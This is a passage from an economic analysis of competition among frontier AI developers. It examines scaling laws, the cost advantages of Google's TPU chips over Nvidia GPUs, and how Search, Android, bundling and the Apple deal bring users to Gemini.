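In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.05, in work that Goldstein and Salib cite. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 measurements implied about 0.15, but only for the part of the loss that training can remove. Both results are dated because the models measured were small by today's standards. Goldstein and Salib's 2026 rule of thumb is that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more training compute. If "several" means between three and six, and doubling performance means halving loss, the exponent is between 0.05 and 0.10.

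These figures suggest that a lead in compute gives a fairly weak advantage. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 2.9 times as much compute as OpenAI used. Even if each had put all of that compute into a single training run, which neither could do, Google's loss would have been only about 5% lower with an exponent of 0.05, or 15% lower with 0.15. If quality is the inverse of loss, Sutton's model allows about twelve firms to survive with an exponent of 0.05 and five with 0.15.

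But customers pay for finished work, not low loss, and a small reduction in errors can matter a great deal in a long task. Suppose an AI agent has to get 100 steps right. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. This may be how to interpret the claim in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) that ten times more data or compute can bring disproportionate gains. The claim is wrong about loss if the power law holds, but it can be right about the tasks a model completes. The value of more compute therefore depends on how well a model already does the tasks customers want done, and can't be determined from the exponent alone.

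### Training runs, experiments and longer answers

A developer can use extra compute to do larger training runs, run more experiments before training, or let the finished model run longer on each question. The economics of these three uses are quite different.

More compute lets a developer do larger training runs. The cost of a run doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so a developer with many users can spread it across them. A larger run lowers the model's loss as the scaling law predicts, as long as the training method stays the same. A rival with better methods can reach the same loss with less compute.

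A developer with more compute can run more experiments, in which researchers test ideas on smaller models before committing to a large run. Korinek and Vipra note that published estimates of training costs usually leave out these trials, and so understate the cost of entry. Running more trials also brings diminishing returns. If the value of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. However, good ideas can build on one another, and a developer that keeps them secret can use them in model after model. Korinek and Vipra observe that AI laboratories published their methods quite freely until ChatGPT appeared and have since become more secretive.

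**More inference per question.** Reasoning models produce many extra tokens as they work through a problem, which makes every question more expensive to answer and so raises c. Suppose this raises the serving cost in the earlier example from $20 to $60. The average cost is now $65 for the developer with 1 billion users and $110 for the one with 100 million. The smaller developer's average cost is 69% higher than the larger one's, down from 180% higher before.

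As developers move compute from training to inference, having more users becomes less of an advantage, and having more chips may become a greater one. Google could offer longer answers when a rival had to ration them. If compute is for sale at a reasonable price, the rival can rent chips and charge customers for the extra tokens, but a developer that cannot get more chips will have to turn customers away or give them shorter answers.

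### Can an early lead grow by itself?

The loop from revenue to compute to better models can widen or narrow a lead, depending on how strongly revenue responds to compute. Suppose one developer has twice its rival's revenue, both spend the same fraction on compute, and the ratio of their revenues in the next round equals the ratio of their compute raised to a power b. The lead grows only if b is above 1. If b is 0.5, the lead shrinks from 2 to 1.4 and then to 1.2. If b is 1.2, it grows from 2 to 2.3 and then to 2.7. Diminishing returns to training push b down, but b could still exceed 1 if most customers choose the best model even when it is only slightly better.

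Investors can also break the loop by letting a developer spend money before earning it. Goldstein and Salib cite a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI in February 2026 and $30 billion for Anthropic in the same month. Google, however, has annual revenue of more than $400 billion, most of it unrelated to selling Gemini, so it can keep buying compute after a disappointing model. Its rivals could find it much harder to raise money after a similar failure.

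User data could produce another loop if more customers meant more data and therefore better models. Goldstein and Salib argue that this loop has mattered much less since developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. With this method, progress depends heavily on how many good practice environments engineers can build. Their argument about user data is persuasive, but having more compute is still largely the same advantage, because every attempt requires compute.

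Korinek and Vipra combine these mechanisms in a theory of market tipping. In the early years of many digital platforms, several companies lost money competing, until the losses drove most of them out and one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra name four forces behind such outcomes:

- economies of scale and scope
- network effects, which make a product more useful to each user as others join
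- data feedback loops
- inertia, because people tend to stay with a product they already use

They find that the first and last apply strongly to foundation models, but that network effects are weak because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. They add a fifth force that platforms lacked: a laboratory with better models can use them to develop the next ones faster.

In their view, rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and they do not claim to know which will grow faster. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, training compute grows about 2.5-fold a year while hardware becomes only 25% more cost-effective, so the cost of training roughly doubles annually. At that rate, demand would also have to double each year to support the same number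 of developers.

Korinek and Vipra also worry that vertical integration will lead to foreclosure, although they grant that once two companies combine, neither has to fear that the other will exploit its dependence. They have the same worry about exclusive contracts. Their main example is Microsoft, which was OpenAI's only cloud provider at the time and had begun to develop its own models.

### Which of these premises have held up?

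Vipra and Korinek's *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, in the version presented in April 2024, described OpenAI and Google as far ahead of other developers, with scores of about 90 on a standard knowledge test against 81 for the next company, Mistral. Korinek and Vipra had to revise that picture within a year. By November, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI was among the top three 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter the market.

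Korinek and Vipra expected compute to remain a bottleneck and spending to keep rising, and later events support both expectations. They put the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. Anthropic's computing capacity cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third. Their doubts about network effects have also held up. Korinek and Vipra had already written that user data was not the main source of better models, so Goldstein and Salib's criticism that the earlier literature missed reinforcement learning applies only partly to them.

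Two of the paper's other premises look weaker. OpenAI escaped its dependence on Microsoft by adding other suppliers, so an exclusive contract proved less binding than the paper had warned. The paper also claimed in 2024 that developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. But in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about twice its entire compute bill, including training, so its prices must have been well above the compute cost of serving customers.

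It is too early to say whether the shake-out they described has begun. Sixteen laboratories passed GPT-4 in 2024, and perhaps four compete at the frontier in 2026, but these counts aren't comparable because passing an old model is much easier than having one of the best.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, uses five conditions for a natural monopoly: a homogeneous product (much the same whoever sells it), economies of scale, economies of scope, sunk costs and network effects. As of late 2026, the evidence on these conditions is mixed. Economies of scope are clearly present, but network effects are weak. Frontier models are similar enough to compete closely, but customers who value their differences will support more than one.

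Developers must invest heavily, but they can recover part of the investment if they fail. A developer cannot recover the money it spent training a model that nobody uses, but it can rent out the hardware, as SpaceX/xAI has done with Anthropic. This makes entry less risky than if failure meant losing the entire investment.

On economies of scale, the RAND analysis treats training compute as a fixed cost and inference compute as a less significant variable cost. That view of inference is out of date. Even on Goldstein and Salib's figures, OpenAI spent about five times as much on serving users as on training a model, and longer reasoning adds to the cost of each answer. The fixed costs of frontier AI are still enormous, but the cost of answering another question is no longer negligible.

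Some authors go further and expect models to become a commodity. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts a market like the electricity grid, with several providers, prices close to cost and most of the value going to users. But while power stations can compete, the wires that carry their electricity are usually a local monopoly. Models could likewise compete fiercely while a few companies still control the compute they run on. *Up the Stack* names cloud computing and chip manufacture as the two infrastructure businesses that have avoided the low profits typical of commodities, the first partly by making it costly for customers to leave. Google already has a large cloud business, so it could profit from competition among models even if Gemini did not win.

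### What should we observe if these theories are right?

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Developers with few users lose money at prices that are profitable for the largest | Developers with a tenth of the leader's users cover their full costs |
| Economies of scope | Companies with many products sell AI more cheaply than companies that only sell models | Developers without such products match their prices and still make money |
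| Endogenous sunk costs | Revenue and research budgets grow together, but the number of frontier developers does not | A larger market attracts more frontier developers |
| Scaling laws | Developers that use the most compute for training and experiments have the best models | Developers with much less compute match them |
| Inference capacity | Developers short of chips limit usage or charge more for long tasks | Long tasks cost much the same everywhere |
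| Self-reinforcing lead | The same developer pulls further ahead each year | The lead changes hands, or outside funding lets rivals catch up |
| Commodity models | Prices fall to the cost of inference and profit margins shrink | Margins stay wide although cheap, similar models are available |

Economies of scale, Sutton's theory and market tipping all predict a small number of developers, so counting developers is a poor way to tell which explanation is right. The predictions differ more on how those developers will compete. Three companies that keep overtaking one another would fit Sutton's theory but would be hard to reconcile with market tipping, in which a lead grows by itself.

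A test of scaling laws on Gemini has to use the compute that Google DeepMind works with, which at the end of 2025 was about as much as OpenAI had. If compute matters a great deal, we should therefore expect a close race between Gemini and GPT in 2026, and a large gap in either direction would be harder to explain.

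## Does designing its own chips make Google's AI cheaper?

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPU costs Google about 40% less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia GPU. It is less clear whether this makes Gemini cheaper than its rivals, because Google also rents and sells TPUs, and a customer could have paid for the ones that run Gemini.

### How a TPU works

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication. The model multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Modern chips multiply quickly, but fetching the numbers from memory and writing the results back takes time and energy. A TPU reduces these memory transfers with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that multiply, add and pass their results directly to their neighbours.

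Suppose two cells in a column hold the weights 3 and 4, and the inputs are 2 and 5. The first cell calculates 2 × 3 = 6 and passes the 6 down. The second calculates 5 × 4 = 20, adds the 6 and passes on 26. The 6 never goes to memory. Each input also moves sideways to the next column, where the cell there multiplies it by a different weight. In a 256 × 256 grid, the chip therefore reads each input once and uses it 256 times. The grid does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle.

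A GPU is more flexible than a TPU because programmers can use its many small processors for almost any parallel task. It also has special units for matrices, and *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) points out that Nvidia's units, like a TPU, use a systolic method. A TPU keeps the weights still while the inputs move past them, whereas in Nvidia's units both sets of numbers move.

The size of the grid matters more in practice. Nvidia's GPUs cut matrices into small tiles, so they handle most shapes well. The current TPU works in blocks 256 numbers wide and fills any gap with zeros. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, one important dimension is 128, so that part of the model can use at most half of the grid. Google can choose Gemini's dimensions to suit the TPU, but customers may bring models designed for GPUs.

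No single chip can run a frontier model, so the links between chips matter too. Google connects each TPU directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite faces are joined. A rack holds 64 chips, and optical switches use mirrors to connect racks into a pod of up to 9,216 chips. In Nvidia's comparable systems, the fast network usually joins 64 or 72 GPUs. A larger pod lets a developer spread a model over more chips without using slower connections, and the mirrors can redirect traffic around a broken chip. Jobs on thousands of TPUs are common, but they rarely use a whole pod because the chance that some chip fails rises with the number of chips.

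### From an inference card to the eighth generation

Google considered building hardware for AI as early as 2006. The need became pressing in 2013, when the company realised that using AI widely would require twice as many data centres (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *TPUv7*). It was using TPUs by 2015, and Jouppi, Young and colleagues published the design in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). Engineers had known about systolic arrays for decades, but *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) describes the TPU as the first commercially successful processor based on one.

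The first TPU was a plug-in card for inference, according to a history by ServeTheHome. The second generation, in 2017, could also train models, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. But until 2023, Google mainly used AI to choose search results and advertisements, which takes less arithmetic per piece of data than a language model does. Partly for that reason, TPUs had much lower peak speeds than Nvidia's best GPUs. The seventh generation, Ironwood, nearly closed the gap. Its peak speed and memory bandwidth are about 10% below those of Nvidia's GB200, though it became generally available a year later.

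In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Training benefits from fast arithmetic across a very large pod of chips. Inference is often limited by memory speed, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token it produces. TPU 8i therefore has more memory than TPU 8t and about 1.3 times the bandwidth, according to NAND Research. It also has a new network layout called Boardfly, which reduces the maximum number of hops a message needs between chips from 16 to seven.

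| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training and inference | Training | Inference |
| Chips in the largest pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| High-bandwidth memory per chip | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory inside the chip itself | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Network layout | Torus | Torus | Boardfly |

Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says a full 8t pod has nearly three times the peak computing speed of an Ironwood pod, and promises 80% better performance per dollar from the 8i. These are Google's own figures. In November 2026, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both chips and two later variants as "coming soon", so Ironwood was the newest TPU most customers could rent.

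### How does Ironwood compare with Nvidia's chips?

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) reports the first third-party inference test of Ironwood. The test ran the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, using 8-bit arithmetic on all three. The costs below are per million tokens and assume that a large company buys the TPUs from Google.

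| Speed of service | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Complete answer in 20 seconds (median) | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Ironwood was 19% cheaper than the B200 in the first comparison and 8% cheaper in the second. Its advantage came mostly from a lower hourly cost, since the Nvidia chips produced more tokens per second over most of the range. Ironwood did best when each chip handled many users at once and each user got slow service. Under those conditions, it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200, but users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.75 seconds on the B200.

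Nvidia's chips still did better in some comparisons. They came out ahead when using 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood doesn't support, but this made the answers somewhat worse. Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system also delivered about 30% more performance per dollar at medium response times, even when the test priced the TPU at Google's own cost. However, the GB300 processed prompts and generated answers on separate groups of chips, which the public TPU software could not yet do well, although Google has done this for Gemini for years.

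The hourly costs in the test are SemiAnalysis's estimates, and Google's engineers helped tune the software. The test also leaves out Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer generation. An earlier benchmark, published by Artificial Analysis in November 2025, had very different results. It found the previous TPU, Trillium, about five times worse per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues objected that it used immature public software and a list price of $2.70 an hour, which no major customer pays. Their objection is reasonable, but a small customer without a discount or its own software engineers might well have seen similar results.

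### How much does Google save by avoiding Nvidia's margin?

Suppose, as an illustration, that a chip bought from Nvidia costs $40,000, a self-designed one costs $24,000, and chips make up 60% of the total cost of compute. If everything else stays the same, the total falls by

0.60 × (1 − 24,000/40,000) = 24%

Google has not published what it pays for a TPU, but Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, which means the $40,000 chip costs about $10,000 to make. If the TPU also costs $10,000 to make, the other $14,000 of its price covers Broadcom's profit and Google's design work. Google then avoids $16,000 of Nvidia's $30,000 margin, a little over half.

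In late 2025 they estimated that an Ironwood, including networking and running costs, cost Google about 44% less than a GB200, a larger saving than in the illustration. If hardware carrying Nvidia's margin made up only 60% of the GB200's total cost, Google's equivalent hardware would have to be 73% cheaper to produce that saving, which would leave almost nothing for Broadcom. The true share is probably higher, because Nvidia also earns a margin on the processors, switches and cables it sells with its GPUs. At 80%, Google's hardware would have to be only 55% cheaper.

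The 2026 test gives a similar answer. It puts Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, and at that cost Ironwood produced 76.7% more tokens per dollar than the B200 in its best case. Since Ironwood generated 9,364 tokens per second and the B200 generated 8,903, the implied hourly cost of a B200 is

$1.03 × 1.767 × (8,903 / 9,364) ≈ $1.73

Google's cost is about 40% lower. The same calculation gives $2.26 for a B300, which makes the TPU 54% cheaper. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

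Google pays Broadcom a substantial part of what it would otherwise pay Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* describes Google as the main designer of the early TPUs, with Broadcom helping in the middle and later stages. Broadcom earns a high margin on the silicon, which is the largest item in the cost of a TPU system. The best public guide to the price is the sale of 400,000 Ironwood TPUs to Anthropic, in finished racks, for about $10 billion, or about $25,000 per chip.

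Google has been trying to reduce its dependence on Broadcom. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* reports that MediaTek joined as a design partner for the eighth generation. In June 2026 Broadcom's chief executive acknowledged losing some of the TPU work, according to TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026). Liu (2026) expects the tenth generation to involve several suppliers, in *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role*. More competition among suppliers should leave Google with a larger share of the avoided margin.

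### Does the saving belong to Gemini?

To an economist, the cost of using a TPU for Gemini includes its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use Google gives up. If Google could have rented the TPU to someone else, using it for Gemini costs Google the lost rent, whatever it paid for the chip.

According to the estimates from late 2025, if an hour on a GB200 costs $100, an equivalent hour on an Ironwood costs Google about $56, and a large customer such as Anthropic can rent one from Google for about $70. When Gemini uses that hour, its accounts might show a cost of $56, but Google gives up the $70 it could have charged a customer. The $14 difference is profit that the chip business could have earned without Gemini.

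On these figures, most of the saving from TPUs is not exclusive to Google. A large customer that rents them gets $30 of the $44 saving, and Google can collect the other $14 by renting out the chip. Google could charge Gemini customers less by covering only its own $56 cost, but its chip business would then be subsidising Gemini by giving up that rental profit.

Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*, reports that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers by October 2026 and was also selling TPU systems for use in other companies' data centres. A month earlier, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, had said that the company's AI servers pay for themselves in under two years, and those with its own chips in half that time, according to Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*. This suggests that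 TPUs are very profitable, but payback depends on a server's revenue as well as its cost, so Kurian's figures don't show how much Gemini saves by using them.

The objection holds only while TPUs are scarce. If Google could get as many as it wanted, it could supply both Gemini and the customer, and an hour for Gemini would cost $56 after all. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google was still "supply constrained". Google also rations its TPUs, which it would hardly need to do if it had enough for everyone. CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026) reports Pichai's explanation of how Google allocates them, and Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* discusses how it balances its own needs with those of customers such as Anthropic.

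Scarcity therefore raises the economic cost of running Gemini. It also makes assured supply more valuable, because a rival may be unable to rent another TPU at $70 and may have to pay $100 for a GB200 or wait. Google can put Gemini first, at least with capacity it has not promised to others. But designing its own chips does not guarantee Google enough data centres or electricity. In late 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that power was Google's main bottleneck and that its slow contracting made the problem worse, because agreements with new data-centre suppliers could take three years.

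Co-design is a better answer to the objection, because Google can plan a chip and a model together, and a customer who runs a different model doesn't necessarily get the resulting gain. Vahdat writes that engineers sized the memory inside the 8i for the working data of reasoning models, and designed Boardfly for the way such models send data between chips. If Gemini got 25% more tokens from a TPU than a typical customer's model does, its cost per token at the full $70 would equal the customer's at $56.

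The 25% is an assumption, and the real number can't be worked out from Google's public figures. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, said that the cost of core AI responses in Search had fallen by more than 30% since the upgrade to Gemini 3. He credited hardware and engineering but did not say how much of the drop came from TPUs. Better software could explain much of it, and developers that rent all their chips can improve their software too.

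Competition from TPUs also lowers costs for Google's rivals. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had installed any TPUs, because Nvidia had reason to fear losing its business. They say Nvidia offset its customers' costs by investing in them, which let it keep its list prices high.

### CUDA and the cost of switching

Nvidia's customers have years of software that depends on CUDA, so a cheaper chip is not enough to make them switch. Most of them use PyTorch rather than write CUDA code directly. Meta created this free toolkit in 2016 with Nvidia's GPUs in mind. By some accounts, developers build more than 85% of AI applications with PyTorch (Wheatley, 2026, *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold*).

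Google built its TPU software mainly around JAX, a different toolkit from PyTorch. PyTorch users could use TPUs only through translation layers, which made programs harder to write and debug. Some Meta researchers used TPUs this way from 2020, but few others at the company adopted them, and Meta cancelled its TPU contracts in 2023.

TorchTPU is Google's attempt to remove the obstacle. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) described the project in April, and Google released the software as open source on 20 October. A developer can now write ordinary PyTorch and name the TPU as the device to use, and Google's compiler turns the program into instructions for the chip. Many existing programs should need only a few changes to their settings.

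Getting a program to run well takes more work, because the most demanding parts of a model still need kernels, small programs that engineers write for a particular chip. Ibarra and colleagues say that a model whose dimensions suit the TPU takes weeks to tune, and that one with awkward dimensions needs new kernels before it can match its performance on a GPU.

These costs matter less to larger customers. Suppose a move to TPUs costs $20 million in engineering and cuts the customer's compute bill by 20%. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on compute recovers the money in about a week, while a company that spends $10 million a year needs ten years. CUDA is therefore a much weaker barrier for frontier developers than for everyone else. Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler experts, was a large TPU customer well before TorchTPU existed.

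If TorchTPU brings smaller companies to TPUs, Google's chip business will gain customers and may be able to charge more, which would raise the opportunity cost of using each TPU for Gemini. TorchTPU may also make it easier for customers to leave TPUs, because ordinary PyTorch code is easier to move back to Nvidia's GPUs, or to Amazon's chips, than code rewritten in JAX.

### Can other companies copy the TPU?

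Only very large buyers can save money by designing a chip, because the design is a fixed cost. If the design costs $500 million, it adds $500 to the cost of each chip for a company that needs a million of them, and $10,000 for one that needs 50,000. The extra $9,500 would cancel more than half of the $16,000 saving in the earlier illustration. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are all big enough to try.

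Amazon has come closest to Google. Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on Amazon's Trainium chips, which shows that they can handle frontier models. At the end of 2025, though, Amazon was shipping less than a quarter as much capacity in its own chips as Google was in TPUs. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, Kurian claimed in September 2026 that Google's business of selling AI chips was twice the size of a cloud rival's. Amazon is also working on the software problem. In the same week as TorchTPU, it announced TorchNeuron, which does a similar job for Trainium. Wheatley reports that Amazon also contributed code to make PyTorch itself less dependent on Nvidia's GPUs.

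Microsoft's experience shows that designing a competitive chip takes more than money and demand. Microsoft designs an accelerator called Maia, but Patel and colleagues described its chip programme in late 2025 as struggling. Without a competitive chip of its own, Microsoft earned more modest returns from renting out Nvidia's.

OpenAI has taken a shorter route to its own chip by hiring Broadcom, which helped Google build the TPU. *Broadcom advances OpenAI custom chip program, expands Anthropic AI compute initiative* (Hsiao, 2026) reported progress on the chip in June, and Broadcom was shipping it by September. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) links Broadcom's strong results that month to AI developers' growing interest in designing their own chips. OpenAI can buy some of the experience that Google spent a decade acquiring, but it still has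 to match the software and network that make thousands of TPUs work together. Google itself needed seven generations of TPUs to come within about 10% of Nvidia's peak speed.

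## Do Search, Android and other Google products win users for Gemini?

OpenAI and Anthropic can rent TPUs or pay for their own chips, but neither has a search engine like Google's or a phone operating system through which to offer its chatbot. Google can offer Gemini through both, and the Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025 to more than a billion a year later. Google's other products probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because Gemini's models improved over the same period and ChatGPT had problems.

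### How many people use Gemini?

The one billion figure is Alphabet's own count of the Gemini app's monthly active users. Alphabet reports use of AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, separately. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports earlier counts of 750 million at the end of 2025 and 950 million in July 2026, so growth had slowed to about 5% a quarter by October. Alphabet does not publish the number of daily users or paying subscribers, or the app's revenue. But Pichai said in July that daily users had tripled in a year, which suggests that people were also opening the app more often.

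The tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users worldwide at the end of May, compared with 1.1 billion for ChatGPT and 245 million for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Google's own figure for Gemini, from less than two months later, was nearly 300 million higher. Some of the gap may arise because an outside tracker could miss people who reach Gemini through a button on an Android phone.

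Other firms measure shares of use, and each counts something different. Comscore counts prompts, which are the questions and instructions that users type, and Keys (2026) reports its American results in *Comscore*. Similarweb measures web traffic, and Something Inc. quotes its shares. YouGov asked Americans who had recently used AI which tool they preferred, and EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports the survey. BrightEdge measures the visits that chatbots send to other websites, and MediaPost's *Google Rediscovers Its Groove, Data Shows* gives each chatbot's share.

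| Measure | Place and date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (Comscore) | US, June 2026 | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Monthly users (Sensor Tower) | World, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web traffic (Similarweb) | World, May 2026 | 53% | 28% | 9% |
| Preferred tool (YouGov) | US, July 2026 | 33.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Visits sent to websites (BrightEdge) | First quarter of 2026 | 81.4% | 11.6% | – |

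The first three measures agree closely, although they come from different firms using different methods. BrightEdge's figures are older and depend on how often each chatbot offers links and how often people click them.

Comscore's series shows the fastest change. Between January and June, Gemini rose from 17% of American prompts to 30%, Claude rose from 2% to 11%, and ChatGPT fell from 70% to 50%. Rijo notes that Comscore disclosed no panel sizes or margins of error for these series. However, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the research drew on between 500,000 and 1 million people who had agreed to let Comscore follow their activity. With that many people, chance would matter less than the risk that volunteers differ from everyone else.

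Neither challenger grew steadily. Claude's desktop conversations reached nearly 40 million in April, then fell to 22.3 million in June, and Gemini slowed in early summer too. ChatGPT's desktop conversations also fell, from 244 million in March, according to Comscore's *How AI Is Reshaping the Consumer Journey and Business Decisions* (2026), to 168 million in June. Summer holidays may explain part of the fall. Over the same three months, ChatGPT's American visitors across all devices rose from 87 million to 99 million, so people were not abandoning it.

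### How Google puts Gemini in front of people

When someone calls up the assistant on an Android phone, the phone opens the default assistant unless they have chosen another. Google has been changing that default from its older Google Assistant to Gemini. Android was on billions of phones before Gemini existed, so Gemini's advantage as the default comes from market power Google already had.

Preinstallation is a weaker advantage because it saves the owner of a new phone a download, but the owner can still ignore the app. Google makes its own Pixel phones, and in *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai named Samsung among the manufacturers bringing Gemini to more devices. Circle to Search, which lets people look up anything they circle on their screen, was by then available on more than 580 million Android devices. Preinstallation also depends on Android's position rather than on computing power, which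 matters only once people start asking questions.

Bundling means selling several products together at one price. Google includes Gemini in Workspace, its office programs, and sells consumers plans that combine stronger Gemini models with extra storage. The cheapest plan, AI Plus, costs $4.99 a month, according to The News International's *Google Gemini access is changing* (2026). Suppose a household would pay $3 a month for storage and $2.50 for a better chatbot. It would not pay $4.99 for either one alone, but it would pay that for both. If it kept the bundle, it would buy a rival chatbot worth $6 to it only at a price below $3.50, because it would already have a chatbot worth $2.50.

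Google could offer such bundles to many existing customers. Pichai reported more than 325 million paid consumer subscriptions at the start of 2026, with YouTube Premium and the storage service Google One among the most popular. Bundling draws on both Google's older market power and its compute, because its existing products make the package attractive and compute determines how much AI Google can include.

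Placing Gemini in Search reaches more people than anything else on this list. Google shows short written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results. People can then ask follow-up questions in AI Mode, which had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026. Guaglione reports that 39.4% of Google's desktop searches in the United States showed an AI Overview in June, up from 25.8% a year earlier. Google has also built Gemini into its Chrome browser, where a feature called Auto Browse carries out tasks on websites.

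Gemini's placement inside Search depends on both Google's search monopoly and its computing power. Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, and an American court ruled in 2024 that it had illegally protected that monopoly. But generating AI answers for so many searches takes a lot of compute. Comscore counted 76 billion searches on American desktops in the first quarter of 2026. If Google handled 80% of them, and about 35% of those had an AI Overview, then Google showed more than 21 billion summaries that quarter on American desktops alone. A developer without a large supply of accelerators could not generate that many, even if Google offered it the space in Search.

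The shares in the table above exclude answers in Search, so they understate how often people use Gemini. Gemini and Search are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) covers a study that stopped comparing AI use with search-engine use because the comparison is no longer reliable.

### Apple's agreement with Google

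Google can also reach people through other companies' products. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, published by Google (2026), Apple said it would build its next generation of models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology under a multi-year agreement. Apple planned to use the new models in a more personalised version of its voice assistant, Siri, during 2026. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* gives spring as the expected start of the rollout.

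The companies did not disclose the price. TechBriefly (2026) cites earlier estimates of about $1 billion. Even $1 billion a year would be less than 0.3% of Alphabet's revenue. TechBriefly also cites a source who said the deal was not exclusive, which would let Apple use other developers' models too.

Campus Technology's *Apple and Google Strike AI Deal to Bring Gemini Models to Siri* (2026) calls the agreement a distribution win for Google, but the win is limited because Siri remains Apple's product. Siri's features still run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on servers under its privacy rules. Using Siri does not make someone a user of the Gemini app, and Apple could replace Gemini with another model without users having to change anything.

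Google's older market power explains less of its agreement with Apple than of the other routes by which Gemini reaches users. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine on the iPhone, but Apple pays Google for Gemini, and chose it after testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreement still depends on compute, because Google needed it to train models Apple would want. Pichai also described Google as Apple's preferred cloud provider.

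### What happens when people change their default?

The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited 2,354 Americans in 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used on their computers. The results cover the 1,461 people who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of participants mainly used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to a control group, where nothing changed, or to one of three treatments.

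| Treatment | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted as their default, and showed them how to set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Paid people to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose | 58% switched for $10, and 33% of those who switched chose to stay |
| Default change | Paid people $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and after two months Bing still had 46% of searches by those who had switched |

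Asking people to choose had almost no effect, because most believed Google was better. Trying Bing changed some minds, and 66% of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. In the default-change group, both learning and inattention kept people on Bing. Of those still using it at the end, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble.

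Allcott and colleagues used these results to model why Google's share is so high. In their model, a third of users never pay attention to their choice of search engine, and the effort of switching has little effect on Google's share. If everyone paid attention and knew how good both search engines were, Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24%. Google would still have a large majority, so users' preferences explain much of its lead.

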